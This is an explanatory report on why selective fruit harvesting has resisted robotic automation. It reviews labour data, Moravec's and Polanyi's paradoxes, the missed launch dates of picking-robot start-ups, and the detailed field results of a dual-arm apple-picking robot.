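# Why physical farm work has resisted automation, and what that implies for forecasts of AI and jobs

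## Hand work on farms and what counts as automating it

Farming, forestry and fishing together employ about a quarter of the world's workers, and the share of the work done by machines varies widely. In rich countries, combine harvesters, which cut, thresh and clean grain as a driver steers them across the field, bring in almost all of the wheat. But workers still pick strawberries for the fresh market by hand, one at a time, sometimes in the same county.

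Researchers have tried to automate fruit picking for decades. In 1985, they showed that a camera could find fruit on a tree and a robot arm could pick it. Forty years later, *Mechanization Efforts in Fruit Harvesting*, by Vougioukas, Karkee and colleagues, reported that no tree-fruit grower had yet adopted a robotic harvester commercially. The question is why machines took over one harvest so thoroughly but have barely changed the other.

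### Mechanisation, robots and two kinds of harvest

Mechanisation means replacing human or animal effort with a machine that a person still drives or directs. The combine is the standard example. Robotic automation is more demanding, because the machine must sense, decide and act on each item or plant without a person directing each action. A prototype apple harvester qualifies because it locates an individual apple with cameras, calculates how to reach it and sends an arm to detach it.

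Whether a machine counts as automating hand work doesn't depend on how modern it is. A satellite-guided combine is full of electronics, but it harvests wheat without assessing individual ears. Mechanising a farm also doesn't always mean mechanising its central task. In some orchards, pickers now stand on hydraulic platforms instead of ladders, and in some fields a mobile conveyor belt shortens the distance they carry heavy loads. These aids reduce the strain on workers' backs and knees, but the workers still pick by hand.

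In a bulk harvest, a machine takes the whole crop in one pass. Combines work this way, as do tree shakers, which grip the trunk of an almond tree and shake down the nuts. In a selective harvest, the picker takes only the ripe, sound items and leaves the rest to grow. A strawberry plant carries flowers, green fruit and ripe fruit at once, so a crew picks the same row every few days for months.

The difference between bulk and selective harvest partly explains why some farm work has resisted automation. Bulk harvest suits mechanisation because the machine doesn't have to locate each plant. It processes everything in its path and separates the grain afterwards. In selective harvest, a person or a robot has to find each fruit, decide whether to pick it, and remove it without bruising it or knocking off its neighbours. A more powerful engine doesn't help with these tasks.

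Whether a crop is harvested by machine depends on the market as well as the plant. Raisin grapes are going to shrivel anyway, so they can take rough handling that would ruin table grapes. The Wilson Center's *US Farm Employment and Farm Workers* reports that when labour costs rose, American growers of raisin grapes turned to machines, berry growers turned to seasonal guest workers, and tomato imports increased. A crop may therefore still be picked by hand because no machine can pick it, or because growers found another way to cope with higher labour costs.

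### How much hand work is left

Picking is the most visible farm task still done by hand, but there are many others. According to Vougioukas and colleagues, American fruit growers still rely mainly on hand labour for pruning (cutting back branches), thinning (removing some flowers or young fruit so that the rest grow larger), and even fertilising and spraying. Crews also plant many vegetable seedlings by hand. Much weeding is hand work too, especially on small farms in Africa and Asia, where families also transplant much of the rice by hand.

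Automating one of these tasks can depend on hand work in another. Picking robots do better in orchards where the trees form a flat, narrow wall of fruit along a trellis, often no more than two feet deep. The trees have to be trained and pruned into that shape year after year, and at present people do most of this careful work by hand.

*Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)* (2025), from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), reports that 916 million people worldwide worked in agriculture, forestry and fishing in 2023, or 26.1% of all employment. The share ranged from 5% in Europe to 46% in Africa. The total includes tractor drivers and trawler crews, so it is best treated as an upper limit on the number of people doing hand work. The same release also gives a figure of nearly 1.3 billion people in "agrifood systems" in 2022, but that figure includes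 jobs beyond the farm and does not measure field labour.

*Farm Labor*, a statistical overview from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, reports 1.18 million hired jobs in US agriculture in 2024, 10% more than in 2010. A long decline in farm employment had ended around 1990. The count includes jobs in crops, livestock and support firms, such as the labour contractors who bring crews to farms. It leaves out farmers and their families, and it misses some small employers that states exempt from unemployment insurance.

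These figures don't include a total for crops alone, and the data support only a rough estimate of somewhere above half a million hired crop jobs, not all of which consist of hand work. In a separate survey of farm employers, crop, nursery and greenhouse workers make up 44% of the people on payrolls. Applying that share to the 1.18 million gives about 520,000. This is probably too low, because the survey excludes contract labour, which the 1.18 million includes, and contract crews work largely in crops. Growth figures for crop-support services (48,400 jobs added since 2010, a rise of 17%) imply that those services alone now have around 330,000 jobs.

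Hired farmworkers of every kind make up less than 1% of US wage and salary workers, but labour is a large expense for fruit growers. It accounts for about 38.5% of the variable costs of US fruit production, meaning the costs that rise and fall with output. In the 2022 Census of Agriculture, labour made up 40% of total production expenses on fruit and tree nut farms, compared with 12% on all farms.

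Hand work has survived on the farms where replacing it would save the most. Based on the census figures, a machine that cut the wage bill by a tenth would save a fruit and nut farm about 4% of its expenses, before the cost of the machine. The average farm would save 1.2%.

Labour's share is low on grain farms partly because the combine has already replaced much of the hand work, and high on fruit farms partly because no comparable machine has arrived. A high labour share is therefore as much a result of failed automation as a reason to expect automation to succeed. It does mean that there was a motive to try. That motive has been growing in fruit and vegetables, where USDA Economic Research Service finds that labour costs have generally risen as a share of gross cash income in recent years, even though the share across all US farms fell from 11.0% in 1998–2000 to 10.4% in 2021–23.

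### Moravec's paradox

The best-known explanation for this sort of failure is Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills easy for people, such as seeing and grasping, are hard for machines, while some intellectual skills that people find hard are easy for machines. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes AI researchers' shock at the results of their own early robot experiments. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to computers so that programs could gather information directly from the world. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table,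 and often failed altogether.

Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had built two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. Researchers still could not build a machine that reliably found and moved the physical pieces.

Moravec explains this by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and we are not especially good at it. We overlook how remarkable the older skills are because all humans and most animals have them, and on this view that is the only reason a strawberry picker looks unskilled.

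Moravec also estimated that matching the human retina would take a billion computations per second, and matching the whole brain ten trillion. By his estimate, the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about level in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the physical world. If computers perceive and move badly because they lack computing power, faster ones should do better. Moravec therefore forecast that general-purpose robots would arrive between 2000 and 2010 and would, among other things, weed lawns. He expected robots able to learn from experience to follow by 2020 and "find jobs everywhere".

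Newer hardware has weakened this part of the argument. A single video-game graphics card now exceeds ten trillion operations per second, so by Moravec's own estimate, a robot in an orchard could carry the computing power of a human brain. Yet people still pick apples by hand. Perhaps the estimate was far too low, or perhaps robots always lacked something besides computing power. The original observation may survive either way, but it describes what machines could do in 1991 and isn't guaranteed to hold forever.

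Moravec's paradox concerns the difficulty of perceiving and acting in a world that nobody has arranged for the machine, not the difficulty of physical work in general. The same essay mentions robots that were already spray-painting and spot-welding cars. In a car factory, each door arrives in the same place at the same angle, so the robot can repeat one motion all day. The paradox therefore helps somewhat in explaining the difference between wheat and strawberries. A contrast between brain work and muscle work does not help, because cutting wheat took enormous muscle and machines took it over long ago.

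### Knowing more than we can tell

Economists usually give a different explanation: tacit knowledge, which people have and use but cannot fully put into words. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "We can know more than we can tell." He pointed out that a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill.

The economist David Autor brought this idea into the study of automation. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor 2014) argues that the gap between what we know and what we can state "foretells much of the history of computerization" over the previous five decades. A conventional computer program is a list of explicit instructions, so somebody must be able to say how to do a task before a program can be written for it. Payroll clerks can explain how they work out a deduction, and a programmer can turn that explanation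 into code. A good picker who is asked how she knows that a berry is ready, or how hard to twist it, may mention the colour and the feel, but she will not give a threshold for redness or a force in newtons.

Moravec's and Polanyi's paradoxes are closely related and often treated as one, but they are different claims and point to different remedies. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) suggests that thirty years of growth in computing may have removed Moravec's obstacle but left Polanyi's in place. If the obstacle is a lack of computing power, the remedy is better chips. If it is a lack of explicit rules, better chips won't help much, and engineers need a machine that can learn the skill from examples without anyone stating the rules.

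That remedy now exists, which makes it hard to use Polanyi's point to separate farm work from office work. Plenty of office work is tacit too. An experienced editor can tell that a paragraph is wrong before she can say why, and a manager may be no better at explaining how she judges the mood of a meeting. Language models learned to write passable prose from examples, without anybody writing down the rules. So tacit knowledge alone cannot be what protects the strawberry picker from automation. If she is protected and the editor is not, the two jobs must differ in some other way, such as how many recorded examples of each skill a machine can learn from.

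Both paradoxes are about what machines can do, but a grower deciding whether to replace a picking crew also has to consider what the machine costs and how many weeks a year it will be useful. Vougioukas and colleagues judge that the existing fruit-picking prototypes, several of which do pick fruit, are not cost-effective for commercial use.

### From farm work to forecasts about AI

Much of the current debate about which jobs AI will change relies on exposure scores. An exposure score measures how much of an occupation's tasks a technology could do, or how much people already use it to do them. It is not in itself a forecast of job loss.

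Recent scores for AI mostly rank cognitive work above manual work, with farm labourers near the bottom. The long struggle to pick fruit by machine lends that ranking some support if the obstacle is that machines cannot see and handle fruit well enough. That would fit Moravec's argument that physical skills are harder to automate than reasoning. But if growers have not used robots because the season is short, or because hiring workers cost less than any machine, then the farm record is mostly evidence about costs and wages, which also affect whether office work is automated.

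We need to know why physical farm work has resisted automation for so long before we can say whether that resistance supports forecasts that cognitive work will be automated first.

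## What picking-robot makers promised and what reached the fields

Engineers have been trying to build fruit-picking machines since the 1960s. In 1968 Schertz and Brown proposed harvesting citrus by machine. Harrell and Slaughter demonstrated a camera-guided picking arm in 1985, and two years later Harrell published an economic analysis of robotic citrus harvesting in Florida. University laboratories built most of the early prototypes, according to Vougioukas and colleagues. Start-ups entered in large numbers only in recent years, and they focused mainly on valuable crops such as apples, strawberries and kiwifruit.

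### Two reviews of the prototypes

*Harvesting Robots for High-Value Crops* (Bac, van Henten and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 50 projects from three decades. None of the robots had reached the market, and average performance had not improved over the period. In apples and citrus, robots with a single arm picked 50% to 84% of all the harvestable fruit on the tree.

A second review, from 2022, covered 47 systems that their developers had tested in fields, orchards or greenhouses since 2000. The systems were built for eleven crops, including strawberries and litchis. Only three picked fast enough to compete with people, and very few had proved reliable enough for commercial work. Most teams had also made the job easier by supporting or simplifying the plants, and only eight said their robot worked in an unmodified setting.

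Of the 47 teams, 28 reported what share of the ripe fruit their robot harvested, and only 13 reported how much fruit it damaged. Eight of those 13 reported damage rates of 10% or more. Teams whose robots rarely damaged fruit would have had good reason to report it, so it seems unlikely that the other 34 robots were much gentler.

### Launch dates and what became of them

Press reports about picking robots often don't distinguish between trials, paid services and routine use. In a trial, the company's engineers run the machine on a grower's crop to see what it can do. In a paid service, the grower pays for the picking. In routine use, growers rely on the machine season after season and plan their crews around it.

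*A Robot That Picks Apples?* (Geranios, 2017) reported that two companies, Abundant Robotics of California and FFRobotics of Israel, were competing to release apple harvesters. FFRobotics said its machine would pick up to 10,000 apples an hour and harvest 85% to 90% of the crop. The strawberry-robot company Harvest CROO made its forecast in 2018, in Michigan Public's *Robots Are Trying To Pick Strawberries*. *Israeli-Developed Drone Will Stop Fruit Growers From Going Bananas* (Pick, 2019) described the plans of Tevel, whose drones pick fruit with a metre-long mechanical claw. DailyRobotics, founded in 2023, says its robot picks two to three times as fast as a person, according to AgFunderNews' *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race*.

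| Company and crop | Promise | When made | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant Robotics, apples | On the market before 2019 | 2017 | Small commercial trials; closed in 2021 |
| FFRobotics, apples | On the market before 2019 | 2017 | Still preparing a harvesting service in 2022; no commercial use by 2025 |
| Harvest CROO, strawberries | Working "for real" in about two years | 2018 | Announced successful field trials in April 2025 |
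| Tevel, apples and stone fruit | Drone fleet on sale in 2020 | 2019 | Picked for a Chilean grower in 2023; now sells in four countries |
| Advanced Farm, apples | Cut growers' peak labour demand by about half within a decade | Between 2022 and 2025 | Closed in 2025 before commercial launch |
| DailyRobotics, strawberries | First robots with a Californian customer in April 2026 | 2025 | Date has passed; deployment unconfirmed |

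Abundant was the front-runner in apples. It tested its vacuum harvester with T&G Global, one of New Zealand's largest apple growers, and with several American customers. Before one Washington harvest, its chief executive, Dan Steere, said in an interview excerpted by Perishable News that it was the first season in which the company was "actually ready to harvest commercially". The company never got beyond small trials. Crowe (2021) reported in *Abundant Robotics shuts down fruit harvesting business* that it put its patents and equipment up for sale in June 2021. A memo to potential buyers cited a lack of "market traction" during the pandemic.

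Abundant's co-founder Curt Salisbury was blunter that December, when he opened a talk to Washington's fruit growers with a picture of a tombstone bearing the company's name. "The simple reason was we ran out of money," he said, according to Good Fruit Grower's *Abundant founder details successes and failure at hort show*. The company had raised $20 million in grants and venture capital. Its prototype took 66 minutes to fill a bin with apples, against a goal of 50. Salisbury said the company had solved the problem of fruit quality, but not speed or reliability. Investors wanted to see thousands of bins picked, and the company had one machine.

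Abundant's business plan would have been difficult even with a faster robot. In Good Fruit Grower's *Business and bots*, Salisbury explained that investors wanted the company to charge growers $20 a bin and keep half as margin. At 66 minutes a bin, a machine that never stopped would fill about 22 bins a day. Abundant planned to work two 90-day seasons a year, one in each hemisphere, so each machine would fill just under 4,000 bins and bring in less than $80,000 a year. Meeting the 50-minute goal would have raised that to only about $104,000, and Geranios had put the likely cost of such machines in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Avi Kahani, FFRobotics' chief executive, pointed out that growers were already paying people far more than $20 a bin.

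Advanced Farm, a Californian company that had started with strawberries, then bought Abundant's harvester to learn from it and began work on its own apple picker. By the 2024 harvest, the Washington Tree Fruit Research Commission, which helped to fund the work, thought the machine was close to what growers needed. A few months later the company laid off its team. Its founder, Kyle Cobb, estimated that it needed another $5 million to $10 million over two seasons to become commercially viable (Good Fruit Grower, *Citing funding shortfall, advanced.farm shuts down work on apple harvester*). Venture capital had dried up, and growers could not make up the shortfall because the apple business was in a slump.

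Companies that grow crops indoors bought other robot makers. AppHarvest, an American greenhouse grower, paid $60 million in April 2021 for Root AI, which was developing a robot for tomatoes, peppers and cucumbers. AppHarvest later went bankrupt and other growers took over its farms, according to The Packer's *Bosch Growers to acquire AppHarvest berry and cucumber farm*. The vertical-farming company Bowery bought Traptic, a Californian strawberry-robot company, in 2022, and Bowery shut down in 2024. Tortuga, another strawberry specialist, now belongs to the indoor strawberry grower Oishii. Indoor growers are natural buyers because they can arrange their plants to suit the robot. But indoor farming has been a risky business, and a robot team can lose its owner for reasons unrelated to how well the robot picks.

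### Where picking robots stand in late 2026

Tevel's fruit-picking drones are the main challenge to the 2025 statement by Vougioukas and colleagues that nobody had yet harvested tree fruit commercially by robot. The drones were due on sale in 2020, but in 2021 Tevel was still running a trial in an Italian orchard to make sure they didn't bruise the fruit. From March to May 2023, they harvested several apple varieties for the Chilean company Unifrutti, according to Fruit Growers News' *Unifrutti deploys Tevel's flying robots to harvest apples* (2023). They have also picked peaches, nectarines and plums at HMC Farms in California, though Tevel calls that work a pilot.

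In November 2026 Tevel showed its drones to more than a hundred growers and researchers in South Tyrol, one of Europe's main apple regions. Tribuna's *Drones con Inteligencia Artificial ya cosechan manzanas en Italia* (2026) reports that the company sells the system in Italy, Israel, Chile and the United States. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, lists the company's stage as "Initial Revenues". This looks like a small paid service, and it is well short of routine use. It fits what Vougioukas and colleagues wrote only if commercial harvesting requires more than a few paying customers, which is a fairly strict standard.

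In Washington, the leading apple state in the US, the robots are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 the agricultural technology company Reservoir announced that it would open a robot-testing farm in the Yakima Valley the following spring (Clarridge, 2026, *Washington's next apple pickers could be robots with vacuum-powered fingers*). The machines due to go there include a prototype apple harvester from AgriDynamics Robotics, whose developers plan to refine it in real orchards. Ines Hanrahan, who directs the research commission that backed both Abundant and Advanced Farm, said that growers would not invest before seeing local tests, and that a machine has to go through a Washington growing season before it is ready.

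Strawberries have attracted more companies, but most of their robots were still in trials in late 2025, according to AgFunderNews. Harvest CROO has made the boldest claim. *Harvest CROO demonstrates automated strawberry harvesting* (2025) announced that the company's machine had matched human performance in a commercial picking operation and was "ready to scale". This could be a breakthrough, but human performance is a loose standard, since co-founder Bob Pitzer had earlier said that crews pick 60% to 90% of the berries they should. Abundant had also declared itself ready. In October 2026, *Why Agricultural Robots Struggle to Pick Strawberries* (Dorn, 2026) described an English farm where robots treat the plants with ultraviolet light to prevent disease, while picking robots still struggle to match people at finding ripe fruit and harvesting it quickly without damage.

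Claims from other crops are harder to assess. Xinhua's *Meet China's AI fruit picker and robot farm dog* (2026) credits a Chinese grape-picking robot with less than 5% damage and up to ten times human efficiency, but gives no location, trial size or definition of efficiency. The Israeli start-up Nanovel says it can pick citrus about 30% more cheaply than people, according to i24NEWS's *Israeli Startup bets on AI-powered robots to solve billion-dollar citrus harvesting challenge* (2026). Neither claim shows that growers depend on these machines.

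Paid use is more likely in greenhouses, where the crop hangs in neat rows and is sheltered from the weather. In 2024 the Japanese manufacturer Denso and its Dutch greenhouse subsidiary Certhon began taking orders in Europe for Artemy, a robot that harvests cherry tomatoes by the truss. However, a machine can be on sale for years before many growers rely on it.

Farm robots that don't pick have found customers. *Robots for agriculture* (Francis, 2025) reports that GUSS Automation has deployed hundreds of driverless sprayers in orchards and vineyards, while commercial use of Agrobot's strawberry picker, one of the earliest, remains limited. On British strawberry farms, robots from Saga Robotics each count more than three million fruits and flowers a night, according to Fruitnet. So robots can already drive themselves along a row and recognise fruit well enough for growers to pay for it. Companies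 have had much more trouble selling robots that must also grasp the fruit.

### How much the missed dates prove

A decade of missed launch dates is weaker evidence than it seems that fruit picking is extraordinarily hard to automate, because the dates are set by founders of picking-robot companies. Someone who thinks a picking robot is twenty years away doesn't found a company to build one, and would struggle to find investors if they did. We should therefore expect founders to miss their dates whether a working robot is five years away or fifty.

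Founders who need investment also have a reason to sound confident in public. In The Packer's *Automated harvest is getting closer*, Harvest CROO's co-founder Gary Wishnatzki said that the milestones expected that season would be "key to us raising a significant amount of money next year". Synphony, a start-up founded in 2025, says on its Y Combinator page that robots "just hit the crossover point with field labor", and invites investors to get in touch. It may be right, but companies have made similar announcements for most of a decade, so this one is weak evidence that robots have reached that point.

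Selection cannot explain everything, because some people with no company to promote were optimistic too. Karen Lewis, who studied the subject at Washington State University, told Geranios in 2017 that both apple companies were likely to hit their production goals. Mike Gempler of the Washington Growers League gave the most cautious forecast in that article, expecting that some growers would use the robots to supplement their regular crews for the next 10 to 20 years. Nine years on, Washington's growers have hosted trials by Abundant and Advanced Farm, but both companies closed before their robots could join the regular crews. When informed outsiders make the same mistake as the founders, it is more likely that the problem was harder than it looked. Salisbury himself concluded that "the problem ended up being much harder than we thought at the outset."

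Lack of money is the other common explanation, and it fits Advanced Farm better than Abundant. Abundant's investors left because the machine was too slow, too expensive and too unreliable, so its funding failure was largely an engineering failure. Advanced Farm seems to have been unlucky in its timing. "The industry needs to know we were close," said Jeff Cleveringa, a member of the research commission. His judgement deserves some caution, because the commission had paid for some of the work and wanted it to succeed, and Pitzer had said "We're close" about his strawberry robot in 2018. Still, Abundant ran for five years on a total of $20 million, and Advanced Farm closed for lack of $10 million or less. Because these sums are small, the failures don't show what a much larger effort would have achieved.

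Newer machines have made some progress, but unevenly. In 2018 Harvest CROO's robot could find and pick just over half of the ripe strawberries, so its 2025 announcement implies a large improvement. The gains are less obvious in apples. Advanced Farm's six-armed prototype picked between 40% and 90% of the fruit, with the best results on the most uniformly trained trees. *2025 Robotic Apple Harvesters*, a Washington State University summary, assumes that current prototypes pick 60% of the crop and leave the rest to people. FFRobotics had promised 85% to 90% eight years earlier. Speed has not changed much either. FFRobotics' 10,000 apples an hour, divided among twelve arms, would have meant one apple per arm every 4.3 seconds. Danny Bernstein, the founder of Reservoir's test farms, told Clarridge that each arm of the AgriDynamics prototype takes three to four seconds in testing.

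Progress is also slower when each company has to start again. Advanced Farm studied Abundant's harvester but did not intend to revive it. The incubator Wavemaker Labs bought Abundant's intellectual property and relaunched the business under a slightly different name, without any of the original employees, according to *Will core changes be enough for Abundant Robots?* (Crowe, 2022). Advanced Farm's own patents and equipment have since gone to CNH Industrial, according to FreshPlaza's *Robotic apple picking tech acquired to boost automation efforts*. CNH is one of the world's largest makers of combine harvesters, and it can wait longer for an apple picker than a start-up that depends on its next funding round.

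## How a robot picks fruit and where it fails

Start-ups rarely publish their robots' failed picks, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what went wrong. University teams do, and one of the most detailed recent accounts comes from engineers at Michigan State University and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), who have built a series of apple robots together. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) describes their latest machine and its trials in Washington State in October 2025.

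The robot rides on a trailer behind a tractor. A driver stops beside a tree and lines up the robot, which then tries to pick every apple within reach before the driver moves on. It has two arms, one mounted above the other, for the upper and lower parts of the tree. Each arm is a hollow tube with a soft silicone cup at the end. An industrial vacuum draws air through the tube, and the suction holds the apple.

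### One pick, step by step

First, a camera fixed to the robot's frame records a colour image and measures the distance to the surfaces in view by timing reflected light. A neural network draws a box around each apple in the colour image, and a second network traces the apple's outline inside the box. If the first network misses an apple, the arm never reaches for it. A false detection usually wastes no more than one attempt, so the engineers set the network to miss fewer apples even if it makes more false detections.

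Software then estimates the apple's position in three dimensions. If the middle of the apple is in clear view, the software uses the distance to that patch of skin. If a leaf covers the middle, it sorts the remaining distance readings into clusters and treats the largest as the apple. If the estimate is wrong, the cup goes to the wrong place.

The software then assigns the apple to one of the arms. It schedules the nearest fruit first, so that an arm reaching further into the tree doesn't bump into apples at the front. It calculates the joint positions that would hold the cup 10 cm in front of the apple and plans a smooth movement to that point. The plan keeps the arm's joints within safe limits but doesn't account for branches. If the arm pushes a branch aside, the apple may move too.

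A valve now opens to start the suction, and the arm takes a full second to cover the last stretch. The suction needs that time to form a seal, and a gentle approach is less likely to knock the apple off the tree. Approaching slowly with the suction on also allows for some error in the estimated distance, because the cup can catch the apple anywhere along the way. A leaf caught between the cup and the skin can still prevent a seal. Pressure sensors detect whether an apple is attached, and if not, the arm stops the attempt and closes its valve. The arms share one vacuum source, so only one can try to attach an apple at a time.

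The cup then turns 180 degrees to break the stem. Twisting takes less force than pulling and shakes the neighbouring apples less, but some stems still hold, most often because the fruit is unripe. As the arm retracts, a branch can knock the apple off the cup. If the apple stays on, the arm releases it over a foam-covered slope, and conveyors carry it to the bin. The camera takes the next picture once an arm has moved out of the way, because a moving arm blurs the image and spoils the distance readings.

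No step in this sequence checks whether the apple is ripe, so the robot can't yet harvest selectively, even though it picks apples one by one. Renfu Lu, who leads the project at USDA, said in *USDA's next-gen apple robot targets 80 percent picking rate* that his team was still developing the ability to check ripeness.

### Why detecting an apple is easier than locating it

To detect an apple, a network only has to recognise that part of an image is apple and not leaf. General-purpose networks are already good at this. Zhu and colleagues started with one that scored 0.75 when prompted with the word "apple", on a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. Further training on a large collection of fruit pictures, and then on just 139 of their own orchard images, raised the score to 0.95.

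To pick the apple, the robot has to recognise it and also work out how far away it is. Much of the difficulty comes from what engineers call occlusion, where leaves, branches, wires or other fruit hide the apple from the camera or block the arm from reaching it. When a leaf covers most of an apple, many of the distance readings in that part of the image come from the leaf. The few that come from the apple may all lie near one edge, so their centre is not the centre of the fruit.

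Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on 124 apples that their system had detected both with and without something in the way. The average error in position was about 1 mm for apples in clear view and about 9 mm for partly hidden ones, and the worst 5% of partly hidden apples were off by nearly 28 mm or more. In laboratory tests, the cup could still form a seal when it was up to 15 mm off-centre, so the robot can cope with the typical partly hidden apple but not with the worst cases. The true range of errors is probably wider, because the test left out apples so well hidden that the network missed them.

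The group's first orchard robot had a far worse version of this problem. In *Algorithm Design and Integration for a Robotic Apple Harvesting System*, Zhang, Lammers and colleagues (2022) reported a detection score of about 94%, on a measure that penalises both missed apples and false alarms. But in the orchard, the robot picked only 52.1% of the apples it attempted. One of the three main causes of failure was error in the distance measurement, which sometimes reached 10 cm, more than the width of most apples.

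An earlier laboratory test had not revealed this. In *System Design and Control of an Apple Harvesting Robot* (2020), the arm came within 2 cm of the apple in all 60 attempts, but the trees were artificial and each apple hung from a metal frame. Such a test can show that the arm goes where the software sends it, but not how often the software will be right about a real tree.

### The Washington trials

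The October 2025 trials took place in two commercial orchards. In Wenatchee, the robot picked Nicoter apples from trees trained into a flat wall of fruit. In Yakima, it picked Envy apples from tall, narrow trees. Both kinds of tree are easier for a robot to pick from than traditional round trees.

Over four days, the arms made 1,738 picking attempts at 195 stops. They detached and delivered the fruit in 80.0% of those attempts, a figure called the per-attempt success rate. The rate was about the same for both arms and in both orchards. The engineers tested the robot on about 250 trees but left some stops out of the results because they were still calibrating or adjusting the machine there. Leaving them out is reasonable for a research prototype, but a grower would have to count those trees as well.

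In the orchard, each arm's cycle time, the time it needs for one complete picking attempt, averaged 7.53 seconds. Indoors, the same robot averaged 3.65 seconds per attempt, but that figure is for both arms together. Two arms that each take 7.53 seconds and never wait for each other would complete an attempt every 3.8 seconds on average, so the orchard figure doesn't show a large drop in speed.

In practice the arms sometimes wait, or one runs out of apples. The group's previous two-armed robot took 8.29 seconds per attempt with one arm and 5.97 seconds with both, so the second arm saved 28% of the time rather than half. The indoor test of the new robot used no fruit. The arms made picking motions at 11 to 20 preset positions, which was a sensible way to test how well they shared the vacuum but left out apples slipping off and leaves getting in the way. Lu estimates four to five seconds per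 apple picked, which is about what two arms would achieve if they rarely waited and a fifth of their attempts failed.

None of these figures seems to include the time that the driver spends moving between trees and lining up the robot.

### How much fruit the robot damaged

The engineers tested for damage in two ways. In Michigan, they graded the robot's apples soon after picking and compared them with apples that people had picked by hand and then sent through the robot's conveyors. Both groups went through the conveyors, so any difference in damage should come from the robot's arm and cup.

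How the robot-picked apples compared with hand-picked ones depended on the variety. Among EverCrisp apples, 98.0% of those picked by the robot earned the top USDA grade, Extra Fancy, compared with 97.3% of those picked by hand. Among Pink Lady apples, 84.7% of the robot-picked fruit and 98.6% of the hand-picked fruit earned that grade. Most of the affected Pink Ladies fell by only one grade, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this variety is more sensitive to suction and twisting. The Michigan test had no group of apples that skipped the conveyors.

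In the Washington test, engineers kept Nicoter apples in cold storage for a month, which gives hidden damage time to appear, and then inspected them.

| How the Nicoter apples were picked | Apples | Bruised | Punctured | Stem pulled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 173 | 1.3% | 6.5% | Not recorded |
| By hand, then through the robot's conveyors | 188 | 1.1% | 10.4% | Not recorded |
| By robot, arms at 95% of full speed | 198 | 2.4% | 11.8% | 33.9% |
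| By robot, arms at 60% of full speed | 188 | 4.9% | 19.1% | 34.0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the robot does limited damage, which seems fair for bruising, but the punctures and missing stems are more worrying. The robot pulled the stem out of a third of the apples, which can tear the skin and let in rot. At the higher speed, most of the extra punctures seem to come from the conveyors, since hand-picked apples that went through them had almost as many. This is encouraging because a conveyor is probably easier to fix than an arm.

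Growers most need to know the packout rate, the share of picked fruit good enough to sell fresh. Neither test measured it directly, and the engineers reported no damage results for the Envy apples.

### Why 80% of attempts is not 80% of the crop

An 80% success rate means that the robot succeeds in 80% of its attempts to pick an apple. The rate leaves out every apple that the robot never tried to pick, because it was out of reach or the network missed it. Picking efficiency includes those apples, since it is the share of all the harvestable fruit on the plant that the picker removes.

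The number of apples left out could be large. With its final settings, the detection system found 81% of the apples that people had marked in a set of test images, and people can mark only the apples they can see. Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot tries to pick 81 of them, once each. At 80% success, it would pick about 65. The real figure could be higher, because removing one apple may reveal another and the robot can try again after a failure. It could also be lower, because some apples are out of reach. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many apples were on the trees, so we can't calculate the picking efficiency from their trials.

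The paper describes 80% as a conservative lower bound on the share of apples harvested, since an apple the robot fails to pick on the first attempt may come off on the second. That bound applies only to the apples the robot attempted, not to all the apples on the tree.

Williams, Ting and colleagues (2019), in *Improvements to and large‐scale evaluation of a robotic kiwifruit harvester*, tested their robot on more than 12,000 kiwifruit in New Zealand. It picked 86.0% of the fruit it could reach but only 55.8% of all the fruit, which implies that about 35% of the fruit was out of its reach.

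Jamie Bell, who worked on the same robot, examined the fruit it left behind. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (Bell, 2019) attributes 67% of these failures to branches, wires and beams, and only 3% to leaves. Bell could see no reason for the remaining 30%. The arms could only approach from below, so a wire running under a kiwifruit was enough to stop the robot from picking it. A better camera would not have helped with most of this fruit, because the obstacle blocked the arm.

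Lu hopes robots will pick 80% of the apples in typical modern orchards and expects people to pick the rest. He puts the current rate at 60% to 80% in Michigan, where the trees are often less uniform. Stavros Vougioukas, who led the 2025 review of fruit mechanisation, is more cautious. In UC Davis' *Stavros Vougioukas on the Future of Farm Robotics*, he hoped robots would pick "maybe half of a crop of apples", and thought even this was probably more than two or three years away.

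### What has improved since 2021

The Michigan State and USDA group has tested four generations of robot in orchards, and its headline success rate has risen from 52% to 80%.

| Season | Robot | Success rate | What the rate counts | Time per attempt, one arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | One arm | 52.1% | Apples attempted | 3.6 seconds (successful picks only) |
| Published 2024 | One arm with an extra joint | 65.2% to 82.4%, depending on the orchard | Not stated in the later papers | Not stated in the later papers |
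| 2024 | Two arms side by side | 80.7% and 79.7% in two orchards | Apples attempted, including repeat attempts | 8.29 seconds |
| 2025 | Two arms, one above the other | 80.0% | Individual attempts | 7.53 seconds |

The success rates in the last two rows look similar only because they are measured differently. The 2024 figure is the share of apples picked, however many attempts each took, while the 2025 figure is the share of attempts that succeeded. *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot tried to pick 607 apples in 2024 and succeeded with 487, of which 64 needed more than one attempt. It therefore made at least 671 attempts, of which at most 73% succeeded. The 2025 robot's rate of 80% is an improvement of at least seven percentage points.

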